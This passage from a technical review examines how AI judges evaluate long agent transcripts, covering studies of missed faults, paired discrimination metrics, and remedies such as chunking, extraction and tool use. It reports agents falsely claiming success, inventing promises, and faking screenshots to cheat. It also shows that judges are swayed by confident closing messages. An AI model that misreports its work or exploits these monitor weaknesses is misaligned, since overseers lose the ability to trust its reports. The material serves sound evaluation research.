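The judge should keep its verdict but be less sure of it. But if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the probability that the verdict is correct falls to 0.31, and the judge should change it. If the same reviewer merely repeats the objection, the judge should not adjust the probability again. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested departed from this standard because they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

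A judge therefore revises well when its verdict follows the evidence, and the number of times it changes its verdict doesn't measure this on its own. A fair test needs some challenges that should change the verdict and some that shouldn't. If a judge has passed the refund run, quoting the customer's request for card B and the payment to card A should change its verdict to a fail, but an expert's unsupported assurance that the refund was fine should not change it back.

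## What judges miss in working transcripts, and how to test for the cause

A judge that wrongly passes the refund run may have none of the weaknesses described so far. It may never have received step 130, or it may have reported the wrong card in a field that nobody reads. Studies of more realistic records suggest that causes like these explain many misses. They also show that a judge can flag most faulty runs without detecting the faults themselves.

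### Defects in an ordering agent

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on a commercial agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program played the customers, in English and Mandarin, for five to nine turns per conversation. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate pass/fail gate gave the official result. The human reviewers read every turn and tool call.

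In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, two of which the automated system had caught. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had flagged. The two results probably measure different things. The batches overlap, and the gate passed every conversation in the larger one, so the two problems must have been caught outside the gate, most likely in the judge's log of low scores.

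Zhang and colleagues divide the defects by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see to notice them. A made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language is visible in a single turn. Other defects, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered, are visible only when the reader compares turns. In one test the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee and then says to confirm the order, so the reader has to go back three turns to see which order is meant. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's ability to catch made-up statistics and wrong-language replies as "medium", and its ability to catch defects that span several turns as between "low" and almost none.

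The judge's own notes suggest that it can connect distant turns, although the ratings, which are not measured rates, make it look as if it can't. It reported a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, most of which require comparing turns. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate used neither the scores nor the notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so a better judge would not have changed its result.

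Nobody checked the judge's notes against human labels, so they don't prove that it read the transcripts well either. In a separate sample of 80 conversations, one annotator found defects in 19% and another in 11%, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of its 220 conversations. If the two sets are similar, many of those notes were false alarms, and a judge that flags about half of all conversations will be right about some of them by chance.

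### Recall without detection

To find out whether a judge with high recall is reacting to the faults, a tester needs to know whether it would flag the same runs without them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where this can be checked. A script handles each request correctly in six steps, from verifying the customer to sending the final reply. A program then changes one thing in a correct run and replays the tool calls so that their results match the change. This produced 400 runs with exact labels: 100 clean ones and 300 with a single fault, 50 for each of six fault types.

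Every faulty run has a clean parent, the correct run it came from. Paired discrimination is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean parents:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(faultyᵢ) − f(cleanᵢ)],

where f is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect judge has a Δ of 1. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and a Δ of 0. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

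The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B. In one version it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The judge's recall on these four ranged from 34% to 76%. But its prompts for each faulty run and the clean parent were identical, so it gave both the same verdict, and Δ was zero for all four types.

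The judge's recall came from its tendency to flag certain replies, even clean ones. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in three other scenarios, so its recall was highest for faults that occur only in refunds. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the same prompts fell to 20–26%, and Δ was still zero.

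In a second version, the same model received every step and was told to check each one. The table shows the share of runs each version flagged, with Δ in brackets.

| Runs | Request and reply only | All steps, told to check each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with faults that leave the reply unchanged | 55% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| 50 in which the agent stops early | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| 50 with an invented promise in the reply | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
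| 100 clean runs | 33% | 0% |

Recall is misleading for the last fault type, invented promises. The first version flagged almost three times as many of them as the second, but was no better at telling them apart from honest replies.

The two versions differ in both input and instructions, so Mohammadi also varied these separately. Telling the judge to check each step did not help when it could see only the reply. When it could see every step but was asked only about the reply, Δ on faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69. The judge caught all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. It detected all of these faults only when it had both the steps and the instruction to check them.

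*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies the same pairing to medical agents and states the general rule that if a fault doesn't change what the judge receives, the expected Δ is zero, regardless of the judge's recall.

Discrimination also determines whether a developer can correct a reported failure rate. Zhang and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology, which is equivalent to

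true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a judge with 20% recall flags 10% of runs. If it never flags a clean run, the true failure rate is 50%. If it flags 5% of clean runs, the true rate is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. The denominator is recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is an unpaired version of Δ. If the judge can't tell faulty runs from clean ones, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

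### The agent's own account of success

Even the judge that checked every step usually accepted what the agent said about its own work. In one run, the agent falsely told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. Overall, the judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, and in 11 of those cases it mentioned the invented sentence in its rationale and accepted it. Eight of the nine it caught were the same sentence, an apology offering a voucher.

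The same weakness appeared when a model, instead of the script, drove the agent. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 such runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops created by the program. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had solved the problem. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. The difference between the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of passed runs flagged was 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge. The step-checking judge no longer had the clear lead it had shown on artificial faults, though the sample is tiny and the checker can't detect every fault.

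*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports rates of "false success", meaning a false claim of completion, from 13% to 89%, depending on the agent's model. On one of its two benchmarks, judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task. On the other, long sequences of actions swayed them, even when the agent had only read data.

A more specific rubric might help. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a model repeatedly revise a general rubric using labelled runs that the judge had got wrong. They tested the result on customer-service runs. In one, a booking tool returned an error about a payment amount that didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had "successfully booked" the flight. The judge passed 9 of 52 failed runs with the general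 rubric, including this one, and 6 with the revised rubric.

Quinn and colleagues describe this as over-crediting "about half as often", but it is a third less, a difference of three runs. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, also passed only 2 of the 10 successful runs under either rubric. Under the general rubric, it passed 20% of successful runs and 17% of failed ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The revised rubric widened the gap between these rates to 8 percentage points.

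### Does it matter where the flaw is?

Neither of the studies that might have shown a position effect reports one. Quinn and colleagues split their results by domain and by length. The judge passed none of the 17 failed runs in the longest third under either rubric, but passed 5 of 18 in the shortest third under the general rubric. A length effect would produce the opposite pattern, though a judge that passes so few runs of any kind is a poor test.

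*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 652 generated pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair were about the same document, but one had a flaw in a single turn. A judge got credit only if it named the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Each pair was given a difficulty rating. The hardest flaws were failing to ask for clarification (a median rating of 1,525) and disorganised answers (1,475). The easiest were needless refusals and made-up answers (both 849). Contradicting an earlier turn and forgetting an earlier instruction fell in between.

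This is evidence against simply dividing defects into those that judges can see in one turn and those that they miss because they have to compare several. A reader can recognise both of the hardest flaws within one exchange. But Tang and colleagues told the judges that one conversation contained exactly one bad response, so the judges had to locate a flaw, not decide whether there was one. They report results by flaw type, user behaviour and subject, and could also calculate accuracy by position, because each item records which turn has the flaw. However, their full example has only three turns, and results from such short conversations would be weak evidence of how judges perform at step 130 of 200.

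In *StepShield* (2026), a judge monitoring rogue agents scored 0.68 when the agent went wrong in the first quarter of a run and 0.49 when it went wrong in the last quarter. However, the score depends on how soon the judge reacts, and the researchers did not test the same fault at different positions.

A rubric problem can also look like a position effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the decisive step in failed airline-service runs. The correct answer was the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end. In 32 runs of at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the correct step 6 times. This could be primacy, or GPT-4o may have been looking for the original cause. When the researchers told another judge what they meant by the decisive step, its average choice moved from 14% to 54% of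 the way through the run in one set of runs, and from 28% to 73% in another. Its accuracy roughly doubled, but always choosing the last step would still have been more accurate.

### Four explanations for a miss

When a judge passes the refund to card A, a tester should start with the explanation that is cheapest to check.

**The evidence was absent.** The tester can search for both card numbers in the exact prompt the judge received. If the program that prepared the prompt removed step 130, or the judge received only the final reply, there is no point in testing anything else.

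**The rubric was wrong.** The judge may report card A in its rationale but have no criterion to record it under, or it may apply a different definition of failure from the tester's. The tester can add a criterion, such as whether the money went to the card the customer named, without changing the rest of the prompt. The new criterion should raise the flag rate on faulty runs more than on clean parents, since a stricter rubric could make the judge flag everything. Better wording doesn't always help. Tang and colleagues wrote four new prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, and none brought it up to the accuracy of the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt.

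**The judge overlooked the evidence.** The tester can give the judge a short record containing only the request for card B, the refund call and the closing message. If the judge catches the mistake there but misses it in the full transcript, the rubric is probably adequate and the longer record is causing the miss.

**Something else outweighed the evidence.** If the judge names both cards correctly but still passes the run, the tester can replace the agent's closing message with a neutral one of the same length. If Δ rises, the agent's claim of success was influencing the verdict. Because the position stays the same, this test separates the effect of the claim from any extra weight the judge gives to the last message.

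Rationales can help distinguish between these explanations, but they are unreliable. For *Counsel* (2026), Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues had data scientists check 1,131 criticisms that judges had made of individual steps in agent runs. About 49% were right about both the place and the reason, 26% had the right place but a poor reason, and 25% were about a step that was fine. A judge that criticises step 130 may therefore be objecting to something other than the card. The data scientists didn't look for errors the judges had missed.

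### Testing the refund run

The tester first needs faulty runs that differ from their clean parents in only one way. The agent refunds card B at step 130 in the clean parent and card A in the faulty run. *BabelJudge* lists nine ways to damage a correct run, such as changing an argument, deleting a step or padding the run with repeated steps, but reports no results for them. It changes an argument by reversing the text or shifting the number, which would turn card B into a meaningless number instead of the customer's other card and make the mistake too easy to spot. Editing the record by hand can also leave a tool result that doesn't match the call, so replaying the run, as Mohammadi does, is safer.

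Each test then changes one more thing, in the faulty run and the clean parent alike.

| Suspected fault | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate-order bias | Swap two different clean runs of equal quality, then swap a faulty run with its clean parent | The judge favours one slot, even when both runs are clean |
| Evidence-position effect | Move the refund and its result to step 60, 130 or 190, keeping the total length the same | Δ differs between positions |
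| Evidence-order sensitivity | Shuffle the checks on identity, delivery and the age of the order, leaving everything else in place | Verdicts change more often than when the tester repeats one order |
| Weak hypothesis revision | Compare a competent opening with a neutral one of the same length, and reveal the card only at step 190 | Δ is lower after the competent opening |

For the last test, the refund call at step 130 should mention only a "saved card", so passing the run is reasonable at that point. A receipt at step 190 then shows card A in the faulty run and card B in the clean parent. This gives the judge good reason to change its verdict late in the transcript, and the evidence is in the same place after both openings. The tester should also ask the judge which card received the money, to rule out the possibility that it missed the receipt.

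The clean parents matter in every row because rearranging a transcript can change how suspicious it looks. Suppose a judge flags 70% of faulty runs when the refund is at step 190 and 50% when it is at step 130. If it also flags 30% of the clean parents at step 190 and 10% at step 130, Δ is 0.40 at both positions. The judge is then equally good at detecting the mistake at either step, even though the flag rates for faulty runs alone look like a position effect.

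A tester also needs enough pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and c the number in which it flags only the clean parent. Then Δ = (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 100 pairs, b = 60 and c = 5, Δ is 0.55, give or take 0.12. With this many pairs, a comparison of two positions could easily miss a 10-point difference.

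The sample of clean runs also needs to be large to show that a judge's false-alarm rate is low. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs are faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

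## Splitting the transcript and letting the judge look things up

If a judge catches the refund to card A in a short record but misses it in the full transcript, a better rubric probably won't help. The developer can instead split up the transcript, have a model extract the important evidence, or give the judge tools to look through it.

### Three ways to search for a faulty step

The best-known comparison of reading strategies comes from root-cause attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 126 come from teams designed by an algorithm and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each log and the agent responsible.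 The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The researchers tried three strategies on logs of n steps:

- **All at once.** The judge receives the whole log and names the agent and the step in one call. This is flattened single-pass judging.
- **Step by step.** The judge receives step 1, then steps 1 and 2, then steps 1 to 3, and says each time whether the newest step contains an error. The search ends at the first "yes", so it takes up to n calls.
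- **Binary search.** The judge receives the whole log and says which half is more likely to contain the decisive error. It then receives only that half and chooses again, until one step remains. This takes about log₂ n calls, rounded up.

If each step of the refund run is 400 tokens long and we don't count the instructions, the all-at-once method takes one call and 80,000 input tokens. Binary search takes eight calls and about 160,000 tokens, because each segment is half as long as the one before. The step-by-step method takes 130 calls to reach the refund and about 3.4 million tokens, because every call repeats all the earlier steps.

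Step-by-step judging can stop too soon. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, its chance of reaching step 130 is only 0.99¹²⁹, or 27%. Real but harmless mistakes can also stop it. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 7.6 per run, only one of which was decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A step-by-step judge can't take those repairs into account because it never reads past the step it is checking.

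Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice, because it never returns to a half it has discarded. A judge that picks the right half 90% of the time will get all eight choices right in only 43% of runs. Even a correct choice can discard evidence the judge needs. In the refund run, the correct first choice is steps 101 to 200, but this removes the customer's request for card B at step 40. Without that request, a refund to card A looks normal. Binary search also can't report that a run is clean, because it always ends by selecting a step.

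The table gives the percentage of logs on which GPT-4o, the main judge, named the right agent or step without knowing the correct answer to the task.

| Strategy | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
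| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all at once is best for finding the agent and step by step is best for finding the step. Their evidence is clear for agents but much weaker for steps. In the Magentic-One logs, step by step found the correct step in about five logs and all at once in about two, while on the generated teams every strategy did worse than guessing. Better evidence comes from a version in which the judge was also given the correct answer to the task. In that version, step by step found the decisive step in 25.5% of the generated teams' logs, compared with 12.5% for all at once.

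The researchers attribute the all-at-once method's low step accuracy to the difficulty of finding details in a long text. Miscounting may also have contributed, because the judge has to give the position of the faulty entry and the example in the prompt shows entries without numbers. On the Magentic-One logs, the method named the exact step 4.4% of the time, averaged over both versions, but came within five steps of it 43.1% of the time. Numbering the messages, as Scout does, is an easy way to rule out miscounting.

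Combining two strategies raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs to 12.3%. The judge first named an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. This used 149,000 tokens per log, nearly nine times as many as the all-at-once method. If the judge names the wrong agent, the step-by-step search cannot find the right step.

### What newer results add

Choosing a better model now matters more than choosing among these strategies. Qi and colleagues gave seven newer models the full log in one prompt, again without the correct answer. The models found the decisive step in 29% to 47% of the generated teams' logs and 12% to 28% of the Magentic-One logs, so even the weakest beat every strategy in the table. Accuracy still fell as runs got longer, from between 35% and 50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest across the benchmarks in the study.

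*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that low scores largely reflect benchmarks that accept only one cause, when experts can reasonably blame different steps. This objection is less serious when researchers know which error they introduced, as in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. According to *ReCast* (2026), this benchmark has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

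Inserted errors can also be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't compare a claim with earlier evidence. On Who&When Pro's runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the classifier found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59% of runs. The classifier could find the errors from wording alone because the inserted steps are worded differently from the others.

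The position of the error was also easy to guess. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step, a side effect of how the benchmark's creators inserted the error. Small judges trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs "nearly saturated". But a judge trained on similar runs may get a near-perfect score just by learning these patterns.

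Xu and Gao also tested a version of step-by-step judging on AFTraj, a benchmark with 163 failed test runs. The judge checks after each new turn whether and where the run has gone wrong, and the first error it reports counts as its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right on 60.7% of the runs and GPT-4.1 on 50.3%. A word classifier that read only the current turn also scored 50.3%. It was 18 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but 35 points less accurate on errors the agents had made themselves, so the comparison favours the judge for developers whose agents fail naturally.

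In *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model converts each step of the log into a vector, and a small trained network reads the sequence in both directions and scores every step, so no language model has to read the log and write an answer. On Who&When, StepFinder beat the best alternative by 4.76 percentage points for the generated teams and 10.35 for Magentic-One, or about six logs in each group. It took 0.61 seconds per log, compared with 2.92 for the fastest method based on a language model. The network also adjusts its scores for a step's position, which helps if errors in new runs occur in the same places as in the training data but could make the scores less accurate if they don't. Nobody seems to have given StepFinder the kind of test that exposed the weaknesses of the trained ALFAgent judges.

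*AgentRx* (2026) instead has a model write specific checks for a run, some as short programs and some as questions for a language model. A judge then uses the violations the checks found to pick the decisive error. For the refund run, a check might require every refund to go to the card the customer last named. A program can compare two card numbers equally well whether they are two steps apart or ninety, so neither length nor position affects it. But checks can miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. When Qi and colleagues ran AgentRx on seven datasets, it averaged 23.1%, while the same model reading the log directly averaged 25.7%. AgentRx did better on only one dataset, the Magentic-One logs, though these results come from researchers testing a rival method.

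### Judging in chunks

A simpler way to shorten the input is to cut the transcript into chunks, judge each one separately and combine the results. The usual rule is to flag the run if any chunk looks bad, or to give the run the score of its worst chunk. The calls can run in parallel, and if the chunks don't overlap, the judge reads the transcript only once, plus a copy of the instructions for each chunk.

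Chunking is meant to reduce the loss of recall that Martin and Roger found in very long transcripts by giving the judge less text to search at a time. It should work best when the misbehaviour is visible within a few consecutive steps, as in the guardrail tests by Chen, Wu and Hu.

The refund to card A is harder to catch, because chunks of 50 steps would always separate it from the customer's request. Larger chunks help less than one might expect. If two steps are d steps apart and the chunks have w steps, with the cuts falling at random, the chance that both land in the same chunk is

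1 − d/w, if w is greater than d, and zero otherwise.

For steps ninety apart, the chance that both fall in the same chunk is 10% with chunks of 100 steps and 50% with chunks of 180, which is almost the whole run. Overlapping chunks can guarantee that the request and the refund appear together, but the judge has to read more. With chunks of 100 steps, each starting ten steps after the last, it makes 11 calls and reads 1,100 steps instead of 200.

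False alarms also accumulate across chunks. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of clean chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag 26% of clean ten-chunk runs. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. A developer who compares chunking with single-pass judging should therefore include clean runs in the test.

Another option is to give the judge a summary of the rest of the transcript with each chunk. An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that such context can matter a lot. Their method checks each step in full, alongside shorter versions of the earlier steps. When they truncated the earlier steps instead, accuracy on customer-service runs fell from 52.8% to 20.0%. The same model scored 42.8% when it read the truncated log in one call, so examining steps closely with poor context was much worse than not splitting the task.

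But the summary has to preserve the right detail. "The customer requested a refund" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the judge catch the wrong card.

### Judging from an extract

A developer can also use one call to extract the relevant evidence and another to reach a verdict from the extract alone. This keeps the second call's input short and leaves a record that people can inspect, but the second call can't recover anything the first one left out.

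Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this on pairs of answers with known human preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 pairs in both orders under four procedures, for a total of 24,000 judgments:

- In standard judging, the judge compared the answers and gave a verdict in one call.
- In structured judging, it also had to list criteria and exact evidence, but still in one call.
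- With an evidence lock, one call listed the evidence without choosing a winner, and a second call chose from that list without access to the answers.
- With a pointwise lock, two separate calls each assessed one answer, and a third chose between the assessments.

The table shows how often the verdicts matched human preferences, and how often swapping the answers changed the verdict.

| Procedure | Calls | Agreement: Claude / GPT-5 | Changed by a swap: Claude / GPT-5 |
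|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 75.3% / 75.8% | 11% / 8% |
| Structured | 1 | 76.0% / 75.6% | 9% / 8% |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 71.7% / 70.0% | 19% / 16% |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | 67.3% / 69.2% | 19% / 13% |

Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4 to 6 percentage points and raised order inconsistency by 8 to 10. Agreement fell on all three datasets, and Claude wrote more than three times as much text. Structured judging did about as well as standard judging, so asking for evidence did no harm by itself.

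This is probably because the extracts left out important distinctions. A separate model compared Claude's explanations with the human raters' and found that Claude identified the decisive criterion in 72% of cases with structured judging and 65% with the evidence lock. But the lock also added a call, separated the two stages and fixed the list before the verdict, and Singh acknowledges that the experiment can't isolate the effect of each change. A useful control would let the second call read both the extract and the original answers.

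These results don't show whether extraction would harm a judge of long transcripts. The median pair of answers had 1,042 to 3,128 characters, depending on the dataset, which is short enough for any current model to read easily. Shortening the input therefore had no benefit, while extraction could lose information. In a transcript of 200,000 tokens, the benefit of a shorter input might outweigh that loss.

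The closest test on long logs is TrajDebug, the method that Qi and colleagues propose. It works in three stages:

1. A model checks each step for a conflict with the instructions, the earlier record or the agent's own reasoning. It has to quote both the mistake and the text that the mistake contradicts, or discard the finding.
2. The model groups findings about the same requirement or fact. It then decides whether the agent later corrected the mistake, and whether the mistake left a lasting effect, such as a wrong order or a large waste of steps.
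3. The model picks the decisive error from the mistakes with lasting effects, mainly using the quotations rather than the full log.

On the same seven datasets, TrajDebug averaged 34.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same model reading the log directly. The best model reading directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 31.3%. On 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps, TrajDebug found the decisive step in 24.4% and the same model reading directly found it in 17.4%, a difference of six runs.

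Extraction can therefore help on long logs, though the comparison probably overstates the benefit. The direct judge's software truncated long logs, so it may have missed some mistakes because it never received the evidence. TrajDebug also assumes that the run failed and only has to locate the cause. A judge deciding between pass and fail might do worse with such a pipeline, because the detector would list suspected mistakes in good runs too.

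Requiring quotations seems useful in the refund case, because the model would have to quote both the request for card B and the refund to card A to report the mistake. But when it checks step 130, it has only the briefest version of step 40. That version is supposed to preserve important names and unfinished commitments, but if it omits the card, the model may never find the conflict. TrajDebug tries to limit such losses by letting the last stage choose an error outside the list, provided it supplies the missing evidence.

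For most uses, a developer should keep the original transcript available to the judge when it gives its verdict. The extract can then point to particular steps without limiting the evidence the judge can use.

### Giving the judge tools

An agentic judge can go back to the original record as needed. The most direct evidence on whether this helps comes from AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues' benchmark of computer-use recordings.

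Its examples come in pairs. Annotators wrote two similar instructions, A and B, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Recording A counts as a success when paired with instruction A and as a failure when paired with instruction B. The failed example still shows someone competently completing a task, so a judge can't detect it by looking for confusion or crashes. When the researchers removed the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of both the successes and the failures successful.

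After reviewing the labels, the researchers kept 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows the results on the 528 hardest examples. Each arrow goes from the direct judge's score to the same model's score with tools.

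| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Successes passed | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% → 80.9% | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% → 69.2% | 85.9% → 67.4% | 47.2% → 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% → 77.7% | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% → 64.6% | 95.2% → 77.1% | 43.9% → 52.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% → 70.4% | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% |
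| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% → 46.8% | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% |

Tools clearly helped GPT-5.5 and made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score. With tools, both Qwen models rejected more failures but also many more successes. A developer using such a judge to select training data would lose good runs, while one screening for dangerous actions might accept that trade. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks of human preferences.

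These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tools, as Lù and colleagues point out. The direct judges received every screenshot reduced to 512 × 332 pixels. For Gemini and Qwen, the software also combined four screenshots into one image, while GPT-5.5 received them separately. The agentic judges could open individual screenshots from disk. GPT-5.5's improvement may therefore come partly from clearer images or from fewer images in the prompt.

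The two models also used different harnesses, the software that runs the judge and provides its tools. GPT-5.5 used Codex and Qwen used OpenCode. Switching GPT-5.5 to OpenCode lowered its score to 77.2%, still well above its direct score. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands, all below its direct score. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't come just from their harnesses, although a poor harness can lower a score by more than tools raise it.

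The choice of examples may also have disadvantaged the Qwen models with tools. The researchers selected the hard examples by running three open models with tools, including an earlier Qwen, and keeping the examples these models often got wrong. A newer Qwen with tools might well make similar mistakes. On the easier examples, Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 2.4 points with tools, while GPT-5.5 gained 8.2.

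A judge with access to the whole record may read little of it. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run on average, and Gemma 4 31B opened one. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and gained almost nothing, so reading more isn't always enough. Claude Opus 4.7, also using tools, passed a run in which the agent completed the requested project update but posted it to a channel for the whole company. Tools also don't protect a judge from confirmation bias when its instructions contain a misleading note.

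A developer can structure the judge's search, as *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does. Its judge divides each required result into three to eight specific claims. It then looks through files, screenshots and the agent's actions to check each claim, and must cite evidence for its findings. It also looks for nine kinds of cheating, such as drawing a fake screenshot, and gives the run zero if it can quote clear evidence of one. In the refund case, "the money went to card B" would be a separate claim, so a polite closing message couldn't satisfy it.

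GPT-5.5's pass rate as an agent was 33.3% under this judge, compared with 53.5% under a judge that received only the final files and did not check for cheating. The difference therefore shows the combined effect of the record, the tools and stricter rules. A direct judge with the full transcript might have caught many of the same problems. The lower pass rate is also not necessarily more accurate. The researchers checked verdicts against the runs but don't report an error rate, and GPT-5.5 judged its own work.

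Agentic judging is also expensive. On AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 used about 514,000 input tokens and cost $0.40 per run, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.66. At those prices, judging 10,000 runs would cost $4,000 to $6,600. A developer could save money by using tools only on runs where a cheaper judge has low confidence, but this would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

### Choosing a remedy

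The table lists the main remedies, including three from earlier sections. Costs are relative to one direct call unless the table gives another measure.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it costs | New error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge both candidate orders and average | Candidate-order bias | Twice the calls | Leaves close pairs without a winner |
| Average over orders of interchangeable evidence | Evidence-order sensitivity | One call per order | Destroys meaning if the order mattered |
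| Step-by-step search | Difficulty locating an error in a long log | Up to n calls, with input growing roughly as n² | Stops at a false alarm or a mistake the agent later repairs |
| Binary search | Difficulty locating an error in a long log | About log₂ n calls and twice the input | Discards the half with the error, or the evidence needed to recognise it |
| Judge in chunks | Length and evidence-position effects | One call per chunk, and more input if chunks overlap | Misses conflicts between chunks and accumulates false alarms |
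| Judge from an extract | Length and evidence-position effects | At least one extra call | Can't recover evidence that the extract omits |
| Write specific checks, as in AgentRx | Failure to compare distant steps | Calls to write the checks and run some of them | Misses mistakes that no check covers |
| Train a small model to score steps, as in StepFinder | Slow, costly reading of long logs | Labelled runs for training, but little per log afterwards | Learns patterns peculiar to the training logs |
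| Give the judge tools | Missing or badly placed evidence | $0.40 to $0.66 per run for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on AgentHorizon | Leaves decisive evidence unopened, or rejects more good runs |
| Continual Search | Early stopping and weak hypothesis revision | Two to three times the cost of the agentic judge's first answer | Abandons a correct verdict, especially on short logs |
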